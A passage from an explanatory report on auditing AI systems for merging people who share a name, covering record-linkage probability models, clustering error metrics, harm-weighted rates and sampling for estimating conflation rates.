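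The matching name multiplies the odds that the passage is about her by 95,000, but the passage is still much more likely to be about one of the 39 other people. If the occupation also matches, she becomes the most likely subject, though a system that linked every such passage to her would be wrong about one time in three. Comparing birth years then settles whether the passage is about her.

With a more common name, the same details are weaker evidence. If 4,000 people shared the name, agreement on all three fields would give odds of only 1.2. Fellegi and Sunter's formulas reflect this by giving rarer names a larger weight. But a system can give an apparently rare name too much weight. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of "Siohban", which is probably a misspelling of Siobhan rather than a very rare name. Two records with the same misspelling would get an enormous weight,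 so the software lets users set a minimum value for u.

A disagreement doesn't rule out a match, because people move house and clerks mistype dates. In another example from Splink, date of birth and city count against a match, but the forename, surname and email address outweigh them, and the probability of a match is 99.9%.

### Two thresholds and a pile for review

Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one. Pairs in between are possible links, which a person inspects in a step called clerical review. Newcombe and colleagues had earlier checked pairs by hand when the odds were less than about 1,000 to 1 in either direction, by looking up the full Christian names on the original forms.

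The operator can set the thresholds by weighing the harm of errors against the effort of review. As Binette and Steorts explain, Tepping proposed in 1968 that the software take whichever of the three actions has the lowest expected loss. Suppose a missed match counts as a loss of 1, a false match as 20 and a review as 0.5. If reviewers are always right, the best policy is to reject pairs with odds below 1, link pairs with odds above 39 and review the rest. The passage that agrees on name and occupation then goes to review, and comparing birth years would get it linked or rejected. If the passage reports a crime and a false match counts as 200, the upper threshold rises to 399, and even the passage with odds of 122 needs human review.

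Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule sends the fewest pairs to review of any rule that uses the same fields and stays within the same two error limits. The operator sets both limits in advance. One caps the share of non-matching pairs that the software may link, and the other caps the share of matching pairs that it may reject.

The proof ranks every possible pattern of agreements and disagreements by its ratio of m to u. Linking the pairs with a given pattern adds some true matches, measured by m, and uses some of the permitted false matches, measured by u. Working down from the top of the ranking therefore links the most true matches for each false one. The same reasoning, from the bottom up, shows which pairs to reject.

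The theorem does not guarantee that errors will be few. It takes the fields and the values of m and u as given, and it limits false matches as a share of the non-matching pairs, not of the links. In the first section's database, which has 10 million non-matching pairs, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow 100 false links alongside 45 true ones. Fellegi and Sunter point out that the prior odds play no part in their theorem, but an auditor needs those odds to work out what share of the links is wrong.

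*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), a review of statistical work on linked data, calls the choice of thresholds subjective. Binette and Steorts report that staff set the thresholds for the 1990 US census by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. The model's predicted error rates also tend to be inaccurate in practice, so an auditor should ask for rates measured on checked pairs.

### Details that depend on each other

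Adding the weights assumes that, among pairs of different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Suppose the woman is a surgeon, and both the question and the passage mention that she works in a hospital. If 2% of the population works in a hospital and m is 0.9, this detail has a ratio of 45, which would raise the odds from 2.1 to 96 and the probability from 68% to 99%. But nearly all surgeons work in hospitals, so once the occupation agrees, the hospital adds almost no evidence and the true odds are still about 2.

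Names have the same problem. "Mohammed Khan" is a relatively common full name, according to Splink, even though neither the first name nor the surname is especially frequent, so software that weighs them separately will overrate the match. After reducing names to phonetic codes, Newcombe and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the surname pairs in their marriage file were unique. But one pair of Indian names, one passed from father to son and the other from mother to daughter, appeared in about 100 marriages.

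Records of two relatives can match in nearly every detail. Binette and Steorts give an example from testimonies about killings in El Salvador's civil war. One record names Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and another "Jiliam Rmaos", and both give the same date of death in 1986 and the same municipality. The records could describe one man or a father and son.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method would be robust to such dependence if the files contained enough identifying information. A 2019 study described by Binette and Steorts partly supports them. Modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. The details in short passages about namesakes probably distinguish them poorly, so an operator should count closely related details, such as a job and a workplace, as one field.

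### Famous namesakes

The prior odds in the example are based on a passage being equally likely to be about anyone in the country, but real collections contain far more about famous people. Suppose the collection has 1,000 passages with the woman's name, of which 900 are about a singer and the rest are spread evenly over the other 39 people, including her. A passage with her name then has only about 1 chance in 390 of being about her, compared with roughly 1 in 40 under the equal-chance assumption. Agreement on occupation and birth year raises the odds to about 13 instead of 122, so the pair goes to review under the thresholds above. If the user had asked about the singer, the name alone would have given odds of 9.

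An operator can correct for this by estimating the prior from the number of passages about each namesake. This requires knowing at least roughly who the passages are about, but hand-checking a sample for the most common names may be enough.

Language models seem to favour the more famous entity by default when several share a name. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with a marked name and up to 16 candidate entities, and asked which one the name referred to. In several news reports about matches, GPT-5.4-mini took "England" to mean the country, although the national football team was on the list and the text clearly described a sporting event. This default may well do no harm on average, but the errors will fall mostly on people and organisations with a better-known namesake.

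### Chains of links

The basic model scores each pair of records on its own, even though links from A to B and from B to C imply that A and C also match. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) gives the example of two records in one list, A₁ and A₂, and two in another, B₁ and B₂. After comparing A₁ with both B records and A₂ with B₁, the software can often infer whether A₂ matches B₂, which saves work as long as the earlier links are correct.

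Suppose passage A gives the birth year of Dick Hanley the swimmer, passage C describes the career of Dick Hanley the coach, and passage B says only that Dick Hanley had ties to Evanston, which fits both men. If the software gives Evanston a high weight, it may link A to B and B to C. A common grouping method puts all records connected by a chain of links into one group, which would merge the swimmer with the coach without comparing A and C. Long chains are risky even when each link looks safe. If each of ten links has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is wrong.

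Binette and Steorts describe an alternative called correlation clustering, which looks for the grouping that agrees with the most pairwise decisions, counting both links within groups and non-links between groups. In the Hanley case, this count would produce a tie. Putting all three passages together agrees with both links but not the non-link, while separating C agrees with the A–B link and the A–C non-link but not the B–C link. Adding up the weights of the pairs within each group favors separating C over a single group. If A–B and B–C each score +3 and A–C scores −8, a single group totals −2, and keeping only A and B together totals +3. Keeping only B and C together also totals +3, so the safest course is to leave B unassigned.

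Scoring pairs separately can also link one record to several others. *Analysis of Linked Files* reports that Jaro dealt with this in 1989 by choosing the best set of one-to-one links before applying the thresholds. A collection with one article per person allows a similar rule, because a passage with a single subject can belong to the swimmer's article or the coach's, but not both.

### From records to passages

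To apply the model to an answer, an auditor can work through these steps:

1. Extract the identifying details from each retrieved passage, along with its document's title and any identifier. For people, useful details include the full name, birth and death years, occupation, employer and places. Mark anything the passage doesn't give as missing.
2. Do the same for the question.
3. Compare each passage with the question, to find passages about the wrong entity.
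4. Compare the passages with each other, to find out how many entities they cover. This matters most when the question contains only a name.
5. Link, reject or review each pair according to the thresholds, then check the groups for chains.

Five passages make only ten pairs, so an auditor can compare them by hand for a sample of answers. A language model can extract the details to compare, but its mistakes lower m, the probability that a detail matches when both passages are about the same entity. Differences between sources also lower m. For example, a passage about a coach's youth may call him a player. The operator should therefore estimate m from pairs of passages known to be about the same entity, using the same extraction software. The frequency of each value in the collection is a reasonable first estimate of u, the probability that a detail matches when the passages are about different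 entities.

When the possible namesakes are known, frequencies from the general population can mislead. Both Hanleys have ties to Evanston, so agreement on the town doesn't help tell them apart and should have a weight of 0. A u based on the whole US population would make that agreement look like strong evidence, because few Americans have any connection to Evanston.

Passages omit details far more often than birth certificates do. A 100-word chunk that gives only the woman's name can't get above odds of 0.024, however good the software is. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) points out that Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds, which the operator sets by error rate, have to change with each pattern of missing fields. A threshold tuned on full articles therefore doesn't guarantee the same error rates on chunks. Thresholds based on how harmful each kind of error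 is don't have to change in this way as long as the odds are accurate, because odds of 39 mean the same probability of a match whichever fields produced them.

The retriever also limits what an auditor can find, because nobody compares passages it didn't return. Record linkage has an equivalent step, called blocking, in which software compares only records that already look alike, such as those with similar-sounding surnames. Fellegi and Sunter showed that this lowers the rate of false matches but raises the rate of missed ones. An audit that looks only at retrieved passages will therefore undercount missed matches.

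### How well the model fits the three forms of conflation

The model best fits cases where namesakes are merged, because it was designed for this problem. Each passage acts as a record, and since the names match, the other details determine whether the passages are about the same entity.

The model also handles many substitutions. If the question is about Moderna and the passage names Entegris, the different names are usually enough to reject the pair. If the passage only says "we", the company's name has to come from the filing. Combination products are harder to classify. The label for clindamycin with tretinoin doesn't match tretinoin alone, but it isn't for an unrelated drug either, and the model has no category for "contains". An auditor can compare active ingredients as well as names, but someone who knows the drugs must still decide which warnings apply to tretinoin alone.

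The model fits worst when one document describes two people, because it assumes that each record belongs to one entity. Suppose a judgment sentences both Ruiz and Ward. The two defendants share the court, the date, the charge and perhaps the address, so comparing the whole judgment with a question about either would produce a confident match, but it would not show who received which sentence.

If the auditor treats each mention as a separate record, with its own name and facts, "Ruiz" and "Ward" are easy to tell apart. The difficult part is building the records, because someone has to decide whom each "he" or "the defendant" refers to and attach each prison term to the right man. The linkage score can't correct a mistake here, since a record that gives Ward's prison term to Ruiz still has Ruiz's name on it. The same applies to articles about Keene and Hall. For this form of conflation, an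 auditor should check the relation between the person and the fact directly, by reading the sentence in its context.

### Language models as matchers

An operator can give a language model both passages and ask whether they are about the same entity, instead of adding up weights. The model can use clues that aren't in any fixed list of fields. For example, somebody who coached in the 1930s can't have been born in 1936.

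Jang, Kim and Ko (2026), in *HELEA*, tested this on hard cases, using pairs of knowledge-graph entries that each have a name and a list of facts. One test set, drawn from DBpedia and Wikidata, has 14,718 pairs that refer to the same thing and 15,000 that don't. Over 99% of the non-matching pairs have identical names. *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, may be a play, a film or a ballet. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

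Matching by name scored 0.579, worse than the 0.662 from calling every pair a match. On the older test, which had no distinct entities with the same name, the same method ranked the right entity first 82.5% of the time. Auditors should therefore ask any operator who reports good matching results how many of the non-matching pairs had the same name.

An embedding model trained on names and facts reached an F1 score of 0.853, which rose to 0.967 when Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, also compared the facts. On a second dataset, which uses the YAGO database, the two models together scored 0.931. YAGO lists about 9 facts per entity, compared with Wikidata's 29, and Jang and colleagues name sparse context as a limitation. A short chunk of text may offer even less to compare.

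The system that scored 0.967 accepted 96.1% of the true matches, and its precision of 97.3% implies that it also accepted about 2.6% of the non-matching pairs. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of a match by about 37. Matches and non-matches were almost equally common in the test, so most acceptances were right. But for the woman with 39 namesakes, a "yes" would raise the odds from 0.024 to only about 0.9, so the passage would still be slightly more likely to be about someone else. At the accuracy measured on YAGO, the odds would rise to only about 0.35.

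This calculation assumes that the matcher does equally well on her name, which it may not, but it still shows why an operator can't infer a link's reliability from a benchmark score. The operator also shouldn't add the model's result to the weights for occupation and birth year, because the model has already used those details and this would count them twice.

In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model decide which entity a name refers to. They compared a reranker, which scored each candidate separately, with a reasoning model, which looked at the ten best candidates together, wrote out its reasoning ten times and took a majority vote. They trained both on Wikipedia text and tested them in three settings. The table compares the best reasoning model of about 4 billion parameters with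 the reranker.

| Setting | Reranker wrong, reasoning right | Reranker right, reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Established benchmarks based on Wikipedia | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Fan wikis, after training on 100 examples from each | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Fan wikis, with no training on them | 9.2% | 3.2% |

Reasoning made no real difference on familiar material but clearly helped on the fan wikis, which cover subjects such as *Star Trek* and Lego. The largest gain there, 8.7 percentage points, came on names that matched an entity's title except for an added label, such as the "swimmer" Wikipedia puts after one Hanley's name. This suggests reasoning could also help distinguish namesakes in a company's own documents, which are also likely to differ from a model's training data. But Haffoudhi and colleagues tested only small models, and fictional universes are an unusual kind of unfamiliar material.

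The two methods disagreed mostly when the reranker's top two candidates had similar scores. Using reasoning only for those cases could save money, but it gained at most 1.1 percentage points over the better method alone, and only 0.29 on the fan wikis without training. The gain was small because similar scores indicate that a case is difficult but not which method is right.

A matcher also has to recognise when none of the candidates is right, and current models are poor at this. Polat and colleagues let their models answer "None of the candidates". The combination with the best overall score, GPT-5.4-mini with a keyword search, gave that answer in only 45.3% of the cases where the search had missed the right entity. In the rest it chose a wrong entity, which is a false match. A small Qwen model with some extra training gave that answer in 55.9% of such cases, but nearly half of all its "None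 of the candidates" answers were wrong. An auditor can test for this weakness by taking questions the system answers correctly and removing every passage about the right person, while keeping the passages about namesakes.

Jang and colleagues advise treating their system's matches as candidates for human review, because a language model can still give biased or invented judgements. Reviewing every match would be too expensive for most operators. The older method can help them choose which matches to review because it can account for how many people share a name, which a model can't determine by comparing two passages. Operators can then reserve review for common names or claims that could do serious harm.

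## Choosing an error metric for the audit

Once an auditor knows whom each passage describes, they still have to choose a metric for the mistakes, and that choice can determine which system looks safer. Statisticians designed the standard measures of linkage error for databases, but the same measures can score an answer if its claims are treated as records.

### Grouping the claims twice

The auditor splits the answer into atomic claims and groups them in two ways:

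- **Predicted clusters** bring together the claims that a reader would take to be about one entity.
- **True clusters** bring together the claims whose sources describe the same entity.

If the answer keeps different people separate, the predicted and true clusters are identical. The Hanley biography has one predicted cluster, because the reader sees one man, but two true clusters, one for the swimmer and one for the coach.

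The auditor needs rules for claims that are hard to assign to one person. A claim with no source should be counted separately as an invention, since otherwise it would look like a claim about another person. A claim that is true of both namesakes, such as "He was American", can be assigned to whichever of them the answer mostly describes. If a source doesn't show whom it is about, the auditor can calculate the score twice, once assuming the source describes the main person and once assuming it describes somebody else.

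Parts of this approach have precedents in coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Researchers in that field have scored clusters since the 1990s. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes three popular scores: MUC, based on links between expressions; B-cubed, based on individual mentions; and CEAF, based on entities.

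Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore comes closest to the grouping proposed here, because it also groups claims by the person a reader would perceive. Their software's counts of how many people each paragraph seemed to describe had a correlation of at least 0.8 with their annotators' counts for each of three models. Software can therefore probably build the predicted clusters.

In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) checked individual links instead. They had language models generate a knowledge base of 38.4 million statements and decide which names referred to the same entity. Of 100 sampled merges between identical names, 98 were correct, and of 100 merges between different names, 91 were. Even small error rates add up over a long chain of links.

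An audit could group the claims in a cited answer by the entity their sources describe, then apply the full set of linkage scores. This proposal is new and appears to be untested. Lee and colleagues point out that true clusters are hard to define when the name in the question could refer to several people. Grouping the claims instead of the name in the question avoids much of this difficulty, provided that each source has an identifiable subject.

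### Definitions

Let P be the set of all pairs of claims that share a predicted cluster, and T the set of all pairs that share a true cluster. Binette and colleagues give the standard definitions:

Pairwise precision = |T ∩ P| / |P|

Pairwise recall = |T ∩ P| / |T|

Precision is the share of pairs that are actually about the same entity, out of those the answer presents that way. Recall is the share of pairs that the answer presents as being about the same entity, out of those that actually are.

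The other scores start from a single claim, r. Write ĉ(r) for its predicted cluster and c(r) for its true cluster.

- **Overclustering error** is |ĉ(r) \ c(r)|, the number of claims grouped with r that are about somebody else.
- **Underclustering error** is |c(r) \ ĉ(r)|, the number of claims about the same entity as r that the answer presents as being about somebody else.
- **B-cubed precision** is the average of |c(r) ∩ ĉ(r)| / |ĉ(r)|, the share of r's predicted cluster that is about the same entity as r. B-cubed recall divides by |c(r)| instead.
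- **Exact-cluster precision** is the share of predicted clusters that are identical to a true cluster.

B-cubed has two versions. Binette and colleagues average within each real entity, then weight every entity equally. The other version weights every claim equally, and its precision equals the average cluster purity score in *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (Barnes, 2014). The two versions can give very different results, so an auditor given a B-cubed score should ask which one it is.

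The paper by Binette and colleagues also contains two slips that could affect code based on it. The sentence that defines underclustering repeats the definition of overclustering, although the formula beside it is right. Its alternative expressions for exact-cluster scores use an indicator that equals 1 for an error, where they need 1 minus that indicator.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims about the swimmer but attributes five to "Richard D. Hanley" and five to "Dick Hanley", as if they were two men. The predicted clusters contain 10 + 10 = 20 pairs, and the true cluster contains 45. Pairwise precision is 1, because the answer never groups claims about different people, but recall is 20/45 ≈ 0.44. Each claim has an underclustering error of 5.

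### A small merge with a large harm

Suppose an answer has ten cited claims that all seem to be about one person. Seven are true of person A and three of person B, and every cited passage supports its sentence. The predicted cluster contains all 45 pairs of claims. The true clusters contain 21 pairs about A and 3 about B, so pairwise precision is 24/45.

In a second answer, nine claims are true of A and one is true of B. That one claim is a criminal conviction.

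| Score | Seven claims about A, three about B | Nine about A, one conviction of B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pairwise precision | 24/45 = 0.53 | 36/45 = 0.80 |
| Pairwise recall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B-cubed precision, averaged over claims | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| B-cubed precision, averaged over entities | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact-cluster precision | 0 | 0 |
| Overclustering error of A's claims | 3 | 1 |
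| Overclustering error of B's claims | 7 | 9 |
| Underclustering error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of claims true of A | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The nine-and-one answer could lead to A losing a job, yet it scores better on most of the measures that detect a merge. The overclustering error for A falls from 3 to 1. All of these scores are based on the number of claims, regardless of what the claims accuse someone of.

Longer answers make this worse. If one of an answer's n claims is about somebody else, pairwise precision is 1 − 2/n, which is 0.80 for ten claims and 0.96 for fifty. A system could therefore improve its score by adding more true facts to an answer that wrongly attributes a criminal conviction to its subject.

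Averaging B-cubed over entities prevents this, but the resulting score is not very informative. If an answer seems to describe one person but its claims come from k people, the score is always 1/k. The John Hemming biography merges three men, so it scores 1/3 however many claims belong to each.

The perfect pairwise recall in both answers is also uninformative, because any answer that seems to describe one person gets that score. Missed matches usually lead to omissions, and omitted claims form no pairs. To find missed matches, the auditor has to apply the same scores to the retrieved passages or the index.

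Like D-FActScore, these scores can miss substitution, because an answer about the wrong Hanley still describes only one man. The auditor therefore has to compare the claims with the question as well as with each other.

### Answer-level and harm-weighted rates

These gaps call for two further numbers. The answer-level conflation rate is simply

number of answers with at least one false match / number of answers checked

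An answer counts as conflated if it presents claims about two entities as claims about one, or presents a claim about another entity as a claim about the one in the question. Each of the two invented answers counts as one conflated answer, as does the biography of the wrong Hanley.

Researchers have already used rates of this kind. Lee and colleagues' "merged answer" category is one example, though it covers only questions with several correct answers. The 7.8% that Caruzzo and colleagues found in their deployed system also qualifies, because it counts drug-disease pairs rather than individual claims.

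An auditor should report the error rate for prompts with ambiguous names as well as the rate for all prompts. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) studied memory systems that store facts about a user's contacts and retrieve them while the user writes a message. They counted a prompt as misattributed if its retrieved text included the requested fact about a different person with the same name. Their reference system did this in 145 of 1,200 prompts, or 12%, but all 145 were among the 223 prompts with an ambiguous name, where the rate was 65%. The 12% mainly reflects how many ambiguous names the researchers put in the test. In 94 of the 145 cases, the right person's fact ranked first and the wrong person's ranked lower, so checking only the top result would have missed these.

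An answer-level error rate can also be too low to be useful in a small test. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) compared an ordinary memory search with two designs that search only the evidence a participant is entitled to see. The ordinary search led to the wrong person in 7 of 9,984 judged answers, and neither restricted design did so in almost 10,000. With so few errors, the planned test could not confirm an improvement, although a later exploratory test favoured the restricted designs (p = 0.0078). The difference was clearer in the search results. As the researchers added material about other people, the share of the right evidence that the ordinary search found in its top five results fell from 0.974 to 0.616, while both restricted designs stayed at 0.974. When merges are this rare, an auditor learns more by also counting retrieved passages about the wrong person.

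The answer-level rate treats a wrong birthplace and a wrong conviction alike. The harm-weighted rate, which is also a new proposal, corrects this:

H = (1/n) × Σᵢ max w(a)

Here n is the number of answers checked, and w(a) is the harm done by attaching claim a to the wrong entity. For each conflated answer i, the auditor takes the largest w(a) among the claims that a reader could attach to the wrong entity. Answers without conflation count as 0. If the question identifies the person, only claims about somebody else can be misattributed. If the question gives only a shared name, the reader might be looking for either namesake, so every claim in the mixed cluster counts.

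The previous section used invented weights of 20 for an ordinary false match and 200 for one that reports a crime, relative to 1 for a missed match. With these weights, the seven-and-three answer scores 20 if its three foreign claims are ordinary, and the nine-and-one answer scores 200. If one system produces 12 ordinary false matches in 1,000 answers and another produces 3 that wrongly report a conviction, the first has the higher answer-level rate (1.2% against 0.3%), but the second has the higher harm-weighted rate (0.60 against 0.24).

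Adding up the weights in each answer, rather than taking the largest, gives two false convictions a worse score than one. But the sum also depends on how the software splits sentences, since "He was convicted of fraud in Ohio in 2012" could be one claim or three. An auditor who first groups claims about the same event can reasonably use the sum.

A more serious objection is that the weights are subjective. Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, report that doctors find it very difficult to weigh a missed diagnosis against a false one, and that researchers have the same trouble with precision and recall. An operator could also adjust the weights after seeing the results. Fixing them in advance prevents that, and publishing the number of merges for each type of claim lets readers apply their own weights. A plain count is also a judgement,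 because it weights every merge equally.

### Pairs in long answers

Binette, York and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* that pairwise scores give a lot of weight to large clusters. An answer with 4 claims has 6 pairs, but one with 40 claims has 780. Suppose an audit covers one accurate answer with 40 claims and 20 short answers that each merge two claims about one person with two about another, so that only 2 of the 6 pairs in each short answer are correct. If the auditor pools all the pairs, precision is (780 + 40)/(780 + 120) = 0.91, even though 20 of the 21 answers are wrong.

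Nanayakkara, Christen and colleagues argue in *Evaluation measure for group-based record linkage* that precision and recall do not suit groups because they evaluate pairs of records. Exact-cluster scores evaluate groups, but Barnes points out that one wrong record makes a whole cluster count as a failure.

For answers, the auditor can avoid much of the problem by calculating precision for each answer and averaging the results, which gives 0.37 in this example. In an index, however, a graph node that mixes two people and holds 40 facts can cause errors in many future answers, so it may deserve more weight than a node with 4. Barnes recommends reporting a cluster score and at least one pairwise score, because pairwise scores are simple and popular. That seems sensible for an index, but the answer-level rate is a better choice for finished answers.

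### Correct non-matches and accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure for record linkage because nearly all pairs of records are non-matches. In the first section's example of an entity with ten records in a large database, software that never linked anything would be more than 99.999% accurate on the pairs involving that entity. Hand and Christen call accuracy meaningless for record linkage for this reason. Precision and recall avoid the problem by ignoring correct non-matches.

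This objection is weaker within a single answer. In the seven-and-three answer, 21 of the 45 pairs are non-matches, so matches and non-matches are fairly balanced. The problem returns if the auditor also pairs claims from different answers, because that would add thousands of easy non-matches.

Ignoring correct non-matches has a drawback too. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, give the example of a cancer test, where it matters how many healthy people the test correctly clears. In an audit, a system that retrieves passages about both Hanleys and keeps them apart has handled a harder case than one that never retrieved the coach, but precision is 1 for both. It is best to report results separately for answers whose retrieved passages covered several namesakes.

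### The F-measure dispute

The F-measure, also called the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In this formula P is precision and R is recall, TP is the number of correct matches found, FP the number of false matches and FN the number of missed ones. Hand and Christen rewrote it as a weighted average:

F = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

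The weight on recall, p, depends on the results of the system being tested. The second section compared a cautious system that made 4 false matches and missed 60 correct ones with a bolder system that made 12 false matches and missed 20 correct ones. Suppose there were 200 correct matches to find.

| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.90 |
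| F-measure | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Weight on recall, p | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Total harm if a false match counts as 20 missed ones | 140 | 260 |

The bold system scores clearly higher on the F-measure, although it does nearly twice as much harm under these weights. The F-measure also weights recall differently for the two systems, at 58% for one and 51% for the other, which Christen and colleagues compare to measuring with an elastic ruler.

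Christen and colleagues limit this criticism to the F-measure read as a weighted average, rather than as a harmonic mean with equal weights. But the F-measure has another problem for people search on either reading. If the number of correct matches to find is fixed, one more missed match always lowers F at least as much as one more false match. The ratio between the two effects is approximately (TP + FP + FN)/TP, so for the cautious system a missed match lowers F about 1.5 times as much as a false one. Where a false match can attach a conviction to the wrong person, the false match should count for more.

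Van Rijsbergen made the original argument for the measure in his 1979 book on search engines. He assumed that users will give up some precision for more recall, but become less willing the more they have already given up. The harmonic mean fits this assumption, but Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean does too. Van Rijsbergen also included a parameter, β, that makes recall more or less important. With β set to 0.5, which favours precision, the bold system still leads by 0.93 to 0.90. The ranking reverses only when β is below about 0.35, and few people could say in advance which value matches a harm ratio of 20.

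Two systems can also have the same F-measure but make very different mistakes. In an example from Christen and colleagues, one classifier makes 12 false positives and 105 false negatives, another makes 148 and 20, and both score 0.769. Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara warn in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results* that such ties can lead people to choose the worse system.

Hand and Christen propose setting the thresholds so that every system makes the same number of links, which gives recall the same weight for all of them. They tried this with four ways of weighting fields in a collection of 1,295 publication records. One was best when recall's weight was below about 0.55, but others did better above that. A later variant, F* = TP/(TP + FP + FN), is easier to interpret than F but always ranks systems in the same order. For an audit, it is simpler to multiply the number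 of errors of each type by the harm that type causes and add up the results.

The measure remains popular despite the criticism. *Optimal F-score Clustering for Bipartite Record Linkage* (2023) chooses links to optimise it. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests language models as matchers and reports an F1 score of 94.95% for GPT-5 Nano. The prompt used to get that score told the model to look for conflicts between two records and to treat them as the same entity if it found none. Two short passages about different Dick Hanleys may contain no conflict, in which case this rule would merge them. The F1 score alone does not show how many of the errors were false matches.

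Reports should therefore always give precision and recall separately, with the number of errors of each type. When an operator quotes only an F-measure, the auditor should ask for those numbers before drawing any conclusion.

### Metrics for four purposes

| Purpose | Main measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release a product | Harm-weighted rate, with a separate limit on serious accusations | Answer-level rate, missed matches and refusals |
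| Comparing systems | Total harm from false and missed matches on the same questions | Counts of each error and the harm ratio at which the ranking reverses |
| Monitoring a live product | Answer-level rate for ambiguous names | Rate for all answers, refusals and overclustering in the index |
| Handling one person's complaint | A list of claims with the entity each source describes | The most harmful wrong claim and the stage where the merge happened |

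A release decision needs a separate limit on serious false accusations, because the average error rate can stay the same when a system reports more false convictions but makes fewer mistakes about birthplaces. The audit should also report refusals, since a system that declines every question never conflates two people. Deng and Sinchaisri likewise score questions that have an answer separately from those that don't, because a system that often returns nothing does well on the second group and badly on the first.

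When comparing systems, the ratio at which their ranking reverses is often more useful than any single score. That ratio is five for the cautious and bold systems, so readers only have to decide whether the true ratio is above or below five, which is much easier than choosing an exact weight.

Comparing systems by recall alone can lead to choosing the wrong one. Deng and Sinchaisri had four language models decide which stored facts were updates of the same item, such as the time of a meeting with a particular colleague. All four recognised more of the true updates than a simpler set of rules did, but the memory systems built on them returned fewer clean results. The models occasionally merged two different items, which removed a fact that was still current.

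**Monitoring** depends on keeping the method fixed. If the operator changes the software that splits answers into claims, pairwise and B-cubed scores can shift even though the answers haven't changed. The answer-level rate is less sensitive to this, because splitting one wrong claim into three still leaves one wrong answer. A rise in questions about common names could also look like a fault in the system unless the report shows ambiguous names separately.

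**A complaint** calls for checking the answer one statement at a time, as the Munich court did. The operator should match each claim to the person its source describes, then remove the wrong claims and keep the rest. A rate doesn't help here, because it makes no difference to someone wrongly described as a criminal that 90% of the claims were true or that the system rarely makes this mistake.

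## Sampling answers and estimating the error rate

An operator deciding whether to release a product does need a rate, and nobody can check every answer by hand. The auditor therefore has to estimate it from a sample, in this order:

1. Define the population of questions that the rate will describe.
2. Measure how many entities in the collection share a name.
3. Draw a sample of questions and put them to the complete system.
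4. Work out which real entity each passage and claim is about.
5. Estimate the rate and its uncertainty.
6. Break the result down by group.

### The population of questions

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend writing down exactly what a study will estimate before measuring anything, as is done in clinical trials. The description covers the population, how data are collected and labelled, the metric, and how scores are combined. For a people-search product, it might read: "the share of answers with at least one false match, among all questions about a named person that users asked in March, as judged by two trained reviewers".

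Questions from AmbigDocs don't belong in the sample, because every one of them is ambiguous by design. Neither do questions that staff made up for a demonstration, which probably favour famous people. The auditor should also state whether the denominator includes refusals, since leaving them out raises the rate. A new product has no log of user questions to draw from, so the auditor has to write questions like the ones users will probably ask, and should state in the report that the rate depends on this guess.

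### Counting namesakes

To estimate the homonymy rate, the auditor can pick entities at random and search the whole collection for others with the same name. Comparing the sampled entities only with each other would miss nearly all the namesakes. If the sample is 1% of the collection, for example, a person's only namesake has about a 1% chance of being in it.

The system's own index is a risky source for the homonymy rate. If it has merged the two Hanleys, the name Dick Hanley appears unique, so more merging lowers the measured rate. In their 2024 study of PatentsView, the public database of US patents, Binette and colleagues found that the rate calculated from the software's own groups had dropped to nearly 5%. For patents up to August 2017, the software's figure fell outside the 95% interval they estimated from a hand-checked sample. They still recommend tracking such statistics, because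 sudden changes are an easy way to spot possible problems. Several of these statistics jumped around 2021, when the algorithm changed.

The number of namesakes matters as well as their existence. Suppose a system wrongly accepts each namesake's passage 2% of the time, and these errors are independent. With k namesakes, the chance of accepting at least one wrong passage is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

The error rate is 2% with one namesake, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty. A retriever that returns only five passages limits this increase, because the generator doesn't receive the rest. Software that builds an index may compare every passage with every other, so it has no such limit.

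### Why small benchmarks flatter a system

A benchmark of a few hundred people leaves out most of their namesakes, and therefore most of the chances to merge them wrongly, so it can overstate precision. Binette and colleagues measured this effect in a 2023 study, using 10,000 synthetic personal records and a deliberately crude matching rule with a true precision of 52%. They drew 200 records, collected all the records of the same people, and calculated precision on that set alone. Over 5,000 repetitions, the result was usually close to 100% and never below 80%.

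They saw the same thing in simulations with patent data, where this naive estimate was nearly always close to 100% while the true precision ranged from 60% to 90%. When they moved 5% of the records to the wrong inventor, the naive estimate was 9.9 percentage points too high on average, and increasing the sample from 100 inventors to 200 or 400 did not reduce the error.

The estimate is wrong because false links usually lead out of the sample. Suppose an inventor has ten patents and the software has added five by a namesake. If the sample includes the inventor but not the namesake, those five patents disappear from the calculation, and all 45 remaining links are correct. The corrected estimate also counts links to people outside the sample:

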